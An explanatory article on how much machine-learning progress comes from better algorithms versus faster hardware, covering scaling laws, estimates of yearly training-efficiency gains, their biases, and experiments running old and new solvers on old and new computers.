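# Algorithmic progress and hardware progress in machine learning: how much each contributes, where software gains on fixed hardware run out, and how long an algorithmic lead lasts

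## What do algorithmic progress and hardware progress mean?

AI systems improve partly because developers train them on more and faster chips, and partly because developers find methods and data that get more out of the same computation. Hardware progress is the gain from faster chips. Algorithmic progress, also called software progress, is the gain from better methods and data. The difference matters for forecasts and policy because a chip shortage or export ban slows hardware progress directly, while a better method can pass between companies without any hardware being shipped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data as a separate input beside compute and algorithms, but most estimates count better data and better methods together as algorithmic progress because they cannot separate the two effects.

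### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For a language model, the total grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

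In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data, so lower is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

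Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss on the company's main test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. Loss covers only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. Researchers have to use benchmark scores to measure gains made after pretraining.

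Loss falls with training compute in a regular way. A scaling law is a curve fitted to that relation, and its usual form is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The second term is the avoidable part of the loss. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted this form to models of images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted E as the randomness of the data, which no model can predict. For very small images they found an exponent of 0.19, so each doubling of compute removes about 12% of the avoidable loss. For language, they took an exponent of only 0.048 from GPT-3, where no floor was yet visible. With that exponent, doubling compute lowers the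 loss by about 3%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much compute.

Such curves are good enough to plan with. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted one to small models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately shortly after the run began. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) sets out a more detailed version, which replaces the single compute term with separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of data. Developers can use it to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text.

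The floor makes loss records easy to misread. Each doubling of compute removes the same share of the remaining avoidable loss, so the reductions shrink and the curve flattens even when nothing has gone wrong. Smaller reductions don't necessarily matter less. Henighan and colleagues adapted their image models to classify pictures and found that classification kept improving with model size after the original loss had levelled off. OpenAI expects something similar for language, though it does not know where the floor is.

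### Algorithmic progress as a shift of the curve

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. On a graph of performance against training compute, a better method's curve lies further to the left. The research group Epoch AI defines software progress as this leftward shift.

The compute-equivalent gain, G, is the size of the shift: the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method. If the new method needs a quarter of the compute, G is 4. Its scaling law is then

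L = E + A·(G·C)^(−a)

and the product G·C is the effective compute. It is the amount of computation that the old method would have needed for the same result, so it has a meaning only relative to some reference method.

Most single improvements are small, and the measured gain depends on which changes to the old method the comparison allows. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) is a typical case. The method adds a second pass through the model during training, which takes about 25% more computation, but the model then learns from fewer tokens. With model size fixed, the standard design needs 1.10 times as much compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.10. If the extra 25% is instead used to train a larger standard model, the two designs perform about equally, and the gain is roughly 1.

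The gain can also depend on the amount of compute. In the simplest case the two curves are parallel on logarithmic axes, and G is the same at every level of compute. A scale-dependent innovation also changes the slope, so its gain grows with training compute. If the old exponent is a₁, the new one is a₂ and the floor is the same, G grows in proportion to C^(a₂/a₁ − 1). With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain four times larger without any further innovation. Whether to credit that increase to the algorithm or to the compute is partly a matter of convention, which is one reason studies disagree.

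Epoch AI contrasts a technique that helps at any scale with one that depends on scale. Layer normalisation, which stabilises the values passing through a network, helped the small networks of 2016 and still helps today. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, helps large models a good deal but small ones only a little. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports testing both types on small copies of GPT-2. The scale-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The scale-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew, so a laboratory that could afford only small experiments might have rejected them.

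Better data shifts the curve too. One way to get it is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied for 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, and distillation alone would not have advanced the field beyond it. It therefore helps to distinguish frontier progress, which reaches a capability for the first time, from catch-up progress, which reaches an existing capability with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress by tracking the models that set a new low in training compute for a given capability score. Catch-up progress can be fast by this measure while frontier progress is much slower.

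### A worked example

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak the program achieves, and the length of the run. Hardware progress is an increase in the operations a chip performs per second, per dollar or per watt. Buying more chips also increases compute, but it counts as spending rather than hardware progress.

Suppose a developer moves to a chip that is twice as fast, buys three times as many of them, and adopts a method that needs a quarter of the compute to reach the same loss. If the run takes as long as before and uses the chips equally well, training compute rises by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6. Epoch AI calls training compute "physical FLOP" in its forecasting model. Effective compute rises by a factor of 6 × 4 = 24, with a factor of 2 from hardware, 3 from spending and 4 from software. Because the factors multiply, their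 shares make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where they are about 22%, 35% and 44%. With GPT-3's scaling exponent of 0.048, the 24-fold increase would lower the loss by about 14%.

The split depends on the units. If the faster chip also costs twice as much, the developer gets no more operations per dollar than before, and the whole sixfold rise in training compute comes from spending. The split also assumes that the new method's gain is the same at both scales. The real factors are far from equal. For instance, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses yearly growth factors of 5 for training compute, 1.37 for hardware efficiency and 3 for algorithmic efficiency.

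### Kinds of software gain, and what "fixed hardware" fixes

The factor of 4 in the example came from needing fewer operations to reach a given performance. Software can also make the same chip run the same operations faster. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory, for other chips or for the next batch of data, and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) treats these delays and a badly chosen model size as separate sources of waste. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a program achieves. An engineer who raises it from 40% to 50% gets 25% more operations from the same machines in the same time. This software gain raises C but doesn't change G, so a study that counts operations will either miss it or attribute it to compute.

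Finally, software can reduce the compute needed to run a trained model. Prices are a poor measure of these savings because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes, they also reflect better hardware, commercial pricing and a trade-off between training compute and the compute needed for use. A developer can cut the compute for each answer about tenfold by training a small model for longer than would otherwise be worthwhile, or by distilling a larger one, but this takes ten to a hundred times more training compute.

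Claims about software gains "on fixed hardware" are ambiguous for this reason. Studies hold different things constant, and so they pick up different gains.

| What stays constant | What can still change | What the measured training gain includes |
|---|---|---|
| The chip design | Number of chips, length of the run, software | Fewer operations, faster execution and extra spending |
| The chip design and the number of chips | Length of the run, software | Fewer operations and faster execution |
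| The total number of operations | Chips, speed, software | Fewer operations only |

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, belongs in the middle row. Contestants use standardised machines and are scored on training time, which fell from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. They can win by finding a method that learns faster or by writing code that uses the chip more efficiently. A laboratory experiment that gives two methods the same number of FLOP belongs in the bottom row, and it would not measure gains from more efficient code.

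### Hardware generations

A hardware generation is the period in which one chip design is the standard for training. Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 belong to three successive generations. Peak speed rises with each generation, but other changes can matter as much. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data reach the arithmetic units, and when it grows more slowly than peak speed, more of the chip sits idle. New number formats let a chip work with shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 added 8-bit arithmetic in such a format, and the B200 added 4-bit. Shorter numbers allow more operations per second and reduce memory traffic, provided the training method can tolerate the rounding. Links between chips also improve. Older servers closely connected eight chips, while B200-generation systems can connect 72.

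A hardware generation has no sharp start date. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems are announced for 2027, but Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, expects most of them to be in place only in 2029. Although this is one person's forecast, the lag affects any estimate of how many years it takes to exploit a new chip, because the count can start at the announcement, at the first deliveries or when most of the machines are running.

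### Three claims about the pace of progress

A common claim is that software gains on a given generation of hardware shrink as techniques mature, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones bring a smaller compute-equivalent gain or take more work. Testing this claim requires measurements of G or of training time on the same machines. A flattening loss curve is not enough, because the loss floor flattens the curve whether or not software gains are shrinking.

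Hardware overhang is performance that existing hardware could deliver but does not yet, because nobody has found or applied the right methods. People often say that developers use up a new hardware generation's potential within a few years. On this view, an overhang opens when a new chip arrives and closes as engineers adapt to it. An overhang can also build up inside one company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a mundane reason: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research to compute it already had. The post offers this as a default hypothesis and does not claim to know that it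 is correct.

The remaining claim is that an advantage in algorithms does not last. An algorithmic lead is the compute-equivalent gain of one developer's methods over a rival's. It excludes improvements that everyone shares, which *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates separately from the efficiency of individual developers. A lead can also be expressed as the number of months the rival needs to reach the developer's current efficiency, which is 12 × ln(lead) / ln(rival's yearly gain). A threefold lead equals one year if the rival's methods become three times as efficient each year, and less than six months if they become ten times as efficient.

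## How fast has training become more efficient, and how is that measured?

Converting an algorithmic lead into months requires an estimate of how fast methods improve. Researchers estimate this by comparing models from different years and calculating how much less training compute the newer ones need for the same result. They usually report a halving time, the number of months it takes for the required compute to fall by half. If the halving time is T months, the compute-equivalent gain grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so a halving time of 12 months means a twofold yearly gain and a halving time of 6 months means a fourfold gain.

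Most recent estimates are that language model training becomes between 3 and 20 times more efficient each year, with wide uncertainty around each estimate. They build on earlier work on image classification, where the measurement is easier to follow.

### Matching a fixed level of performance

The simplest method is to measure how little compute later models need to match an older model's performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took public implementations of later designs, trained each from scratch until it matched that accuracy, and counted the operations this took.

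The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. At the original pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, chip efficiency would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years. Most of EfficientNet's saving came from learning in 22 times fewer passes through the photographs. Each pass also took about half as many operations.

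This method needs few statistical assumptions, but small choices in the experiment change the result. When Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate fall more smoothly during training, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, although final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

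The pace also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved about every 6 months. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so they left out savings from faster code, less precise arithmetic and cheaper computing. Those savings can be large. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching a higher ImageNet standard by a factor of 184, while Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving in operations for that standard.

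A fixed threshold also misses frontier progress, because the count starts only once a model has reached the threshold. Hernandez and Brown suspected that frontier progress was the larger part of progress. They pointed out that reaching the level of the Go program AlphaGo by enlarging an earlier game-playing system might have needed a thousand times more compute, or more. They therefore thought a factor of 44 was probably an underestimate of progress in image classification.

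The choice of threshold can also change the measured pace about tenfold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% ImageNet accuracy, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.7 months at 88%, counting only a model's first guess.

This happens because old methods level off. In an invented example, an old method has an error rate of 0.20 + 0.4·C^(−0.3) and a new one 0.10 + 0.4·C^(−0.3), where C is compute in arbitrary units. To reach a 50% error rate, the old method needs 2.6 times as much compute as the new one. To reach 22%, it needs about 390 times as much, and it can never reach 15%. The same new method therefore looks like a modest improvement when the error threshold is easy to reach and indispensable when it is hard.

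Nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the 88% threshold, which was close to the highest accuracy any model could then reach without extra training data. The choice of threshold matters less at accuracies well below that limit. Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 design, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet.

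### Adding time to the scaling law

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by fitting one formula to many models and letting efficiency improve over time. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet, starting from an existing collection of 124 models. In their formula, a model's effective compute depends on its training compute and year of publication. The halving time is the difference in publication date that improves accuracy as much as doubling the training compute. They found a halving time of 9 months (95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months), or an efficiency gain of 2.5 times per year (1.4 to 8 times).

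Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, carried the method over to text. They collected results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with enough information to use. The measure of performance was the loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They began with a scaling law that has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

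L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more as time passes. If Y is the date of a model and Y₀ a reference date, the formula becomes

L = E + A/(N·e^(n(Y−Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(d(Y−Y₀)))^β

Here n and d are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Training compute grows with N times D, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate n + d, and the halving time is ln 2/(n + d) years. For example, a combined rate of 1.04 a year gives a halving time of 8 months.

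The headline result of *Algorithmic progress in language models* was also a halving time of eight months, equal to a gain of 2.8 times a year. The first version of the paper gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a gain of between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The wider interval pools the results of many variants of the formula, while the narrower one matches the variant that the authors preferred. The estimate from that variant fell from 8.4 months in the first version to 6.1 in the conference version. The authors were sceptical of the very short halving times.

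*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that this approach averages over all thresholds instead of relying on one, but needs a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also assumed a constant pace of improvement. To check this, they let the pace differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly, and the difference was pronounced only for 2017. This is weak evidence against a slowdown up to 2023, because the data were too thin to detect a moderate change in either direction.

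Both teams used the fitted formulas to divide the improvement between algorithms and scale. Each factor's contribution depends on which one changes first. For example, a better method may help a large model more than a small one. The usual solution is the Shapley value. To calculate it, researchers change the old model into the new one a factor at a time, record the improvement at each step, and average each factor's improvement over every possible order.

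For ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 25% to 70% of the improvement between pairs of well-known models, and compute with roughly 30% to 55%. For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited larger models and datasets with 60% to 95%, and algorithms with only 5% to 40%. The algorithmic share shrank over time, from about 41% between a simple recurrent network of 2012 and a more advanced one of 2016 to about 7% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues favor the explanation that spending on compute rose sharply, since they saw no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

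These are shares of the fall in loss. Algorithms get a larger share when progress is measured as growth in effective compute. If the estimated pace held from 2014 to 2023, better methods multiplied effective compute by about 22,000, while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 42% for algorithms and 58% for compute. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. The authors warned against relying on the extrapolation, partly because some methods help only at large scale and others stop helping there.

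### Combining many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia is a poor guide to what current models can do, and the best models reach the top of the scale on most benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, both fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve and is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weak models, hard benchmarks distinguish between strong ones, and models tested on both link the two. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

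To get from capability to efficiency, the authors assumed a straight-line relation:

capability = k·ln(C) + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of a model's methods and data. Estimating k from all models together would be misleading, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The estimate therefore comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation share a training recipe but differ in compute, so differences in their capability should come from compute alone.

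The average slope was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to capability. When b is calculated for every other model using this slope, it rises by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. Producing the same rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

That figure is very sensitive to the slope. Slopes of 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two Llama generations gave yearly gains of about 5 and 4 times, while a slope of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 gave about 20 times. A lower slope means that compute appears to help less, so more of the improvement has to come from methods. The authors could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed. Across the three generations, the results ranged from 1 to 50 times a year.

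Other analyses of the same data gave different estimates. A slope fitted to all models, with the bias just described, lowered the estimated gain to 2.7 times a year, while a simple regression on compute and date raised it to 20. A direct search for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, without using the formula, gave a median of 10, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400.

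Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead asked whether the score attainable with a given amount of compute rises over time. For six benchmarks and thousands of open-weight models (models anyone can download), they plotted scores after all training against pretraining compute and fitted a curve that 98% of the models fall below. If methods improve, more than 2% of the next period's models should score above the old curve.

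On four of the six benchmarks, newer models rarely beat the old curve. Over four periods ending in March 2025, the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98% on tests of general reasoning, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and multi-step reasoning about stories. The clear exception was hard competition mathematics, where attainable scores kept rising. Scores for instruction following also rose, but less and mainly at the start. The same team later tested about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, and again models beat the old curve mainly in mathematics.

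If the curve did not move at all, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 1, which is hard to reconcile with a sixfold yearly gain. The test may explain part of the conflict, because the share of models above the curve could double from 2% to 4% and still count as stable, and the leaderboard periods leave less than a year for change to show. The choice of skills probably matters too. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and mathematics is also where Zhang and colleagues found progress. A single yearly figure may therefore combine fast gains in some skills with slow gains in others.

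Zhang and colleagues also found that the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on the test of professional knowledge between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Some of this rise may be due to scale, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text, and so with more compute.

The table converts the rates to the same unit.

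| Study | What it measured | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores, from 2023 | 6× | 1–50× |

Each study measured a different kind of performance, so the rise in the figures from top to bottom does not establish that progress accelerated. The first three figures also cover a period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

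### Sources of bias

All the formulas have to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, even though compute also grew over time. If each year's models used exactly four times as much compute as the last year's, the data would show how quickly the avoidable loss fell, but not how much of the fall came from compute and how much from better efficiency. A scaling exponent of 0.05 with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fit the data as well as an exponent of 0.04 with a 5.6-fold gain or an exponent of 0.07 with a 1.5-fold gain.

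Real data are not quite so bad, because some models use an unusually large or small amount of compute for their year. According to a comment under the forum post *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, more such models would help a great deal, but researchers cannot easily create them. Innovations that depend on scale often do worse than older methods when trained with very little compute, and few people try to make modern methods work well at that scale.

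Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious problem with the formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used. The formula gives every laboratory the same efficiency at any one date, but some laboratories have better methods than others. Laboratories also know roughly how good their methods are before they decide how much compute and data to use.

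Whitfill considers that the resulting error could go in either direction, depending on how much data laboratories with better methods choose to use. If they use more data than their rivals, the formula attributes gains from the methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they settle for a modest dataset because it is enough to beat their rivals, extra data look less useful than they are, and the formula overestimates algorithmic progress.

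One comparison suggests that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Their fit gave an exponent β for data of about 0.04, while controlled experiments that keep the methods fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, a halving time of 8 months would become six years.

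Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many other ways, and the original explanation for the gap is the scale of the models in the data. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The formula gave an estimate of only 16.5% when better methods tended to come with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to come with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ, but errors of this size would matter for any forecast.

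The Llama-based estimate avoids part of this problem. Its slope comes from models with the same recipe, so differences between laboratories cannot distort it, and each model has its own value of b. The estimate is still a severalfold yearly gain, which counts against the most drastic version of the correction. But this evidence is thin because it rests on twelve models from one company, and compute may help other developers' models more or less than it helps Llama.

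Estimates can also miss the effects of post-training, which is everything that happens to a model after pretraining. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues deliberately excluded it, and so missed techniques such as the training of reasoning models. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests, a figure Epoch AI lists in a review of the evidence. Benchmark scores reflect post-training, but developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. If a study omits that compute, it attributes the resulting improvement to better methods and overestimates the gain.

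Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises scores without a matching rise in general ability. The two available checks suggest that this effect is small, though neither had enough data to rule out a moderate one. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks that none of them reports. Models looked 0.12 capability units better on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues looked for suspiciously high scores on a 2025 mathematics competition among models released after its problems became public. Scores were slightly higher than the same models' results on an older test would predict, but this too could have been chance.

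### An overall estimate

In the review for Epoch AI (2026), Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study of language models and the benchmark index, gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with post-training included. The 80% interval is 2 to 50 times, and Ho says the guess might change from day to day. Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection could be devastating for the 2024 result. The retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which the review also covers, suggest that the measured pace depends on the amount of compute and on which older model is used for comparison.

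Ho still believes that training becomes severalfold more efficient each year, mainly because different methods keep producing estimates of that size. The review lists estimates of 3 and 6 times a year from Ho's own work. It also lists one by Scher, who measured how much less training compute later models need to match earlier ones and found a median of 16 times a year. Whitfill, who raised the objection, worked with Snodin and Becker on another estimate of 3 times a year, with a range from 2 to 40.

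The agreement among these estimates is some evidence, but weaker than four independent measurements would provide. All the estimates use observational data on published models, and later models in those data tend to use more compute. A shared bias could push all the estimates in the same direction.

A comparison of two OpenAI models is easier to interpret. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More compute in the final training run therefore cannot explain the difference. Ho estimates that training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, based on how quickly MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models. This estimate compares only one pair of models on one benchmark.

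The evidence is therefore stronger for a gain of at least twofold a year in recent language models than for any particular figure, and it can't reliably distinguish a threefold gain from a tenfold one. It also can't settle the current pace, because the studies behind Ho's estimate date from 2025 or before and don't cover the much faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026.

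## What happens when new software runs on old hardware?

Comparing published models cannot cleanly separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because methods improved and compute grew over the same years. An experiment can change one and keep the other fixed. The cleanest design is to run an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine. The four results show how much the new program improves performance on each machine, and how much of an improvement the new machine brings with either program.

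All four results are needed because the two gains may not multiply. The entries in this invented example are the seconds taken to solve a problem.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 | 100 |
| New software | 200 | 5 |

The new machine makes the old software 10 times faster, and the new software is 5 times faster than the old on the old machine. Together, the two changes give a speedup of 200 times, more than the 50 times expected from multiplying the separate gains, possibly because the new software divides its work among processor cores that the old machine lacks. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 43% of the improvement if the new machine comes first, and 70% if the new software comes first. The combined gain can also be smaller than the product, for instance when both changes remove the same bottleneck.

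### The time leap challenge

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both old and new programs for the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) on both old and new computers. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They framed the experiment as a contest between new programs on an old computer and old programs on a new one.

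The old programs dated from 1996 to 2003 and the new ones from 2016 to 2019. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a server from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory to solve each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Three new solvers | 94 | 191 |

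Newer software solved 41 more problems on the old computer, and the newer computer solved 27 more with the old software. Making both changes solved 138 more, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Averaging over the two possible orders of making the changes credits software with 76 of the extra problems and hardware with 62. Software's small lead disappears if a team gets credit for every problem that at least one of its solvers handled, because the two teams in the contest then tie at 124.

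Some programs gained far more from the new computer than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which had won a 2019 competition, was the best solver on the new computer, with 195 problems, but the worst of the three modern solvers on the old one, with 77. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that heavy tuning for modern hardware was part of the cause.

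They also warned that the results might not hold for other problems or solvers. They left out the very large problems used in recent competitions because the old computer could not have handled them, and this omission probably makes hardware look less important than it was.

### Better software or software for bigger computers?

If developers tune their programs to current machines, part of what looks like software progress is adaptation to hardware. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two comparisons to separate this adaptation from other software progress. The first reduces a new chess program's compute until it matches an old program running on its original hardware. The second increases the old program's compute until it matches the new one on modern hardware. Each comparison gives a ratio of the old program's compute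 to the new one's. The first ratio measures improvement at the task the old program was designed for, and the second also includes adaptation. If the ratios were 100 and 10,000, for example, much of the apparent progress would come from adaptation.

In the forum post *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke (2020) limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, could examine, to imitate a slower processor. Its strength was measured in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 points, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, at about the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. In 1997, IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, to beat Kasparov. hippke estimated the hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

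This was a simulation, and hippke kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for very old computers. The modern program's advantage also shrank on machines slower than the 486, because no method can do much with so few calculations. hippke expected later programs to have diminishing returns on such machines and guessed that the total gain would stay below a factor of 1,000.

The second comparison was harder because in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), the old program Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern computer, which made the gap impossible to measure. hippke therefore used two versions of Stockfish about eight years apart. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while affordable processors had become about 8 times faster. Giving the older version that eightfold increase closed 30% to 50% of the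 rating gap, which leaves 50% to 70% for software. The figures are ranges because the gap between Stockfish versions is larger when they play each other than when they play many other programs. hippke tested only fast games. Without the opposite comparison for the same pair, the result also doesn't show how much of the 32-fold gain was adaptation.

### When the old software never finishes

Mathematical programming offers a larger test. Linear programming finds the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of a delivery plan, subject to linear constraints. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities, such as the number of lorries, to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from the start and end of that period.

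Unchanged code ran about 20 times faster on a modern desktop computer than on an 870 MHz Pentium III, or about 10 times faster when the modern computer's other cores were busy. Old and new solvers were then compared on the modern computer. Among problems that both could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. Multiplying these by the 20-fold hardware gain gives total speedups of about 180 times for linear problems and 1,000 times for mixed-integer ones.

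But the new solvers would not run on the old computer, so one of the four results is missing, and it is an assumption here that the hardware and software gains multiply. For nine mixed-integer problems, Koch and colleagues directly compared the old solvers on the old computer with the new solvers on the new one. The total gain ranged from 33-fold to almost 44,000-fold.

The average also leaves out the most important change, which is that the new solvers can handle problems the old ones could not solve within a day. Even on the modern computer, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems from a standard collection, while the new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Including such problems in the average requires assigning an arbitrary time to each failure. By varying the time limit and the penalty for failure, Koch and colleagues could produce speed-ups from 37-fold to 8,125-fold.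 Accuracy thresholds that old image classifiers can barely reach cause the same difficulty.

Koch and colleagues also saw hardware and software gains beginning to interfere with each other. Better algorithms reduce the number of branches a solver must explore, but extra processor cores mainly help it explore many branches at once, so they help little when few branches remain. The researchers also found that each new algorithmic idea helped a smaller subset of problems, although every release still brought significant improvements.

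New hardware can also enable new algorithms. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that graphics processors are increasingly effective for solving linear programs. Nobody can test how much an algorithm that relies on graphics processors would gain on a computer from 2001, because that computer had no comparable processor.

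### Is the split always about half and half?

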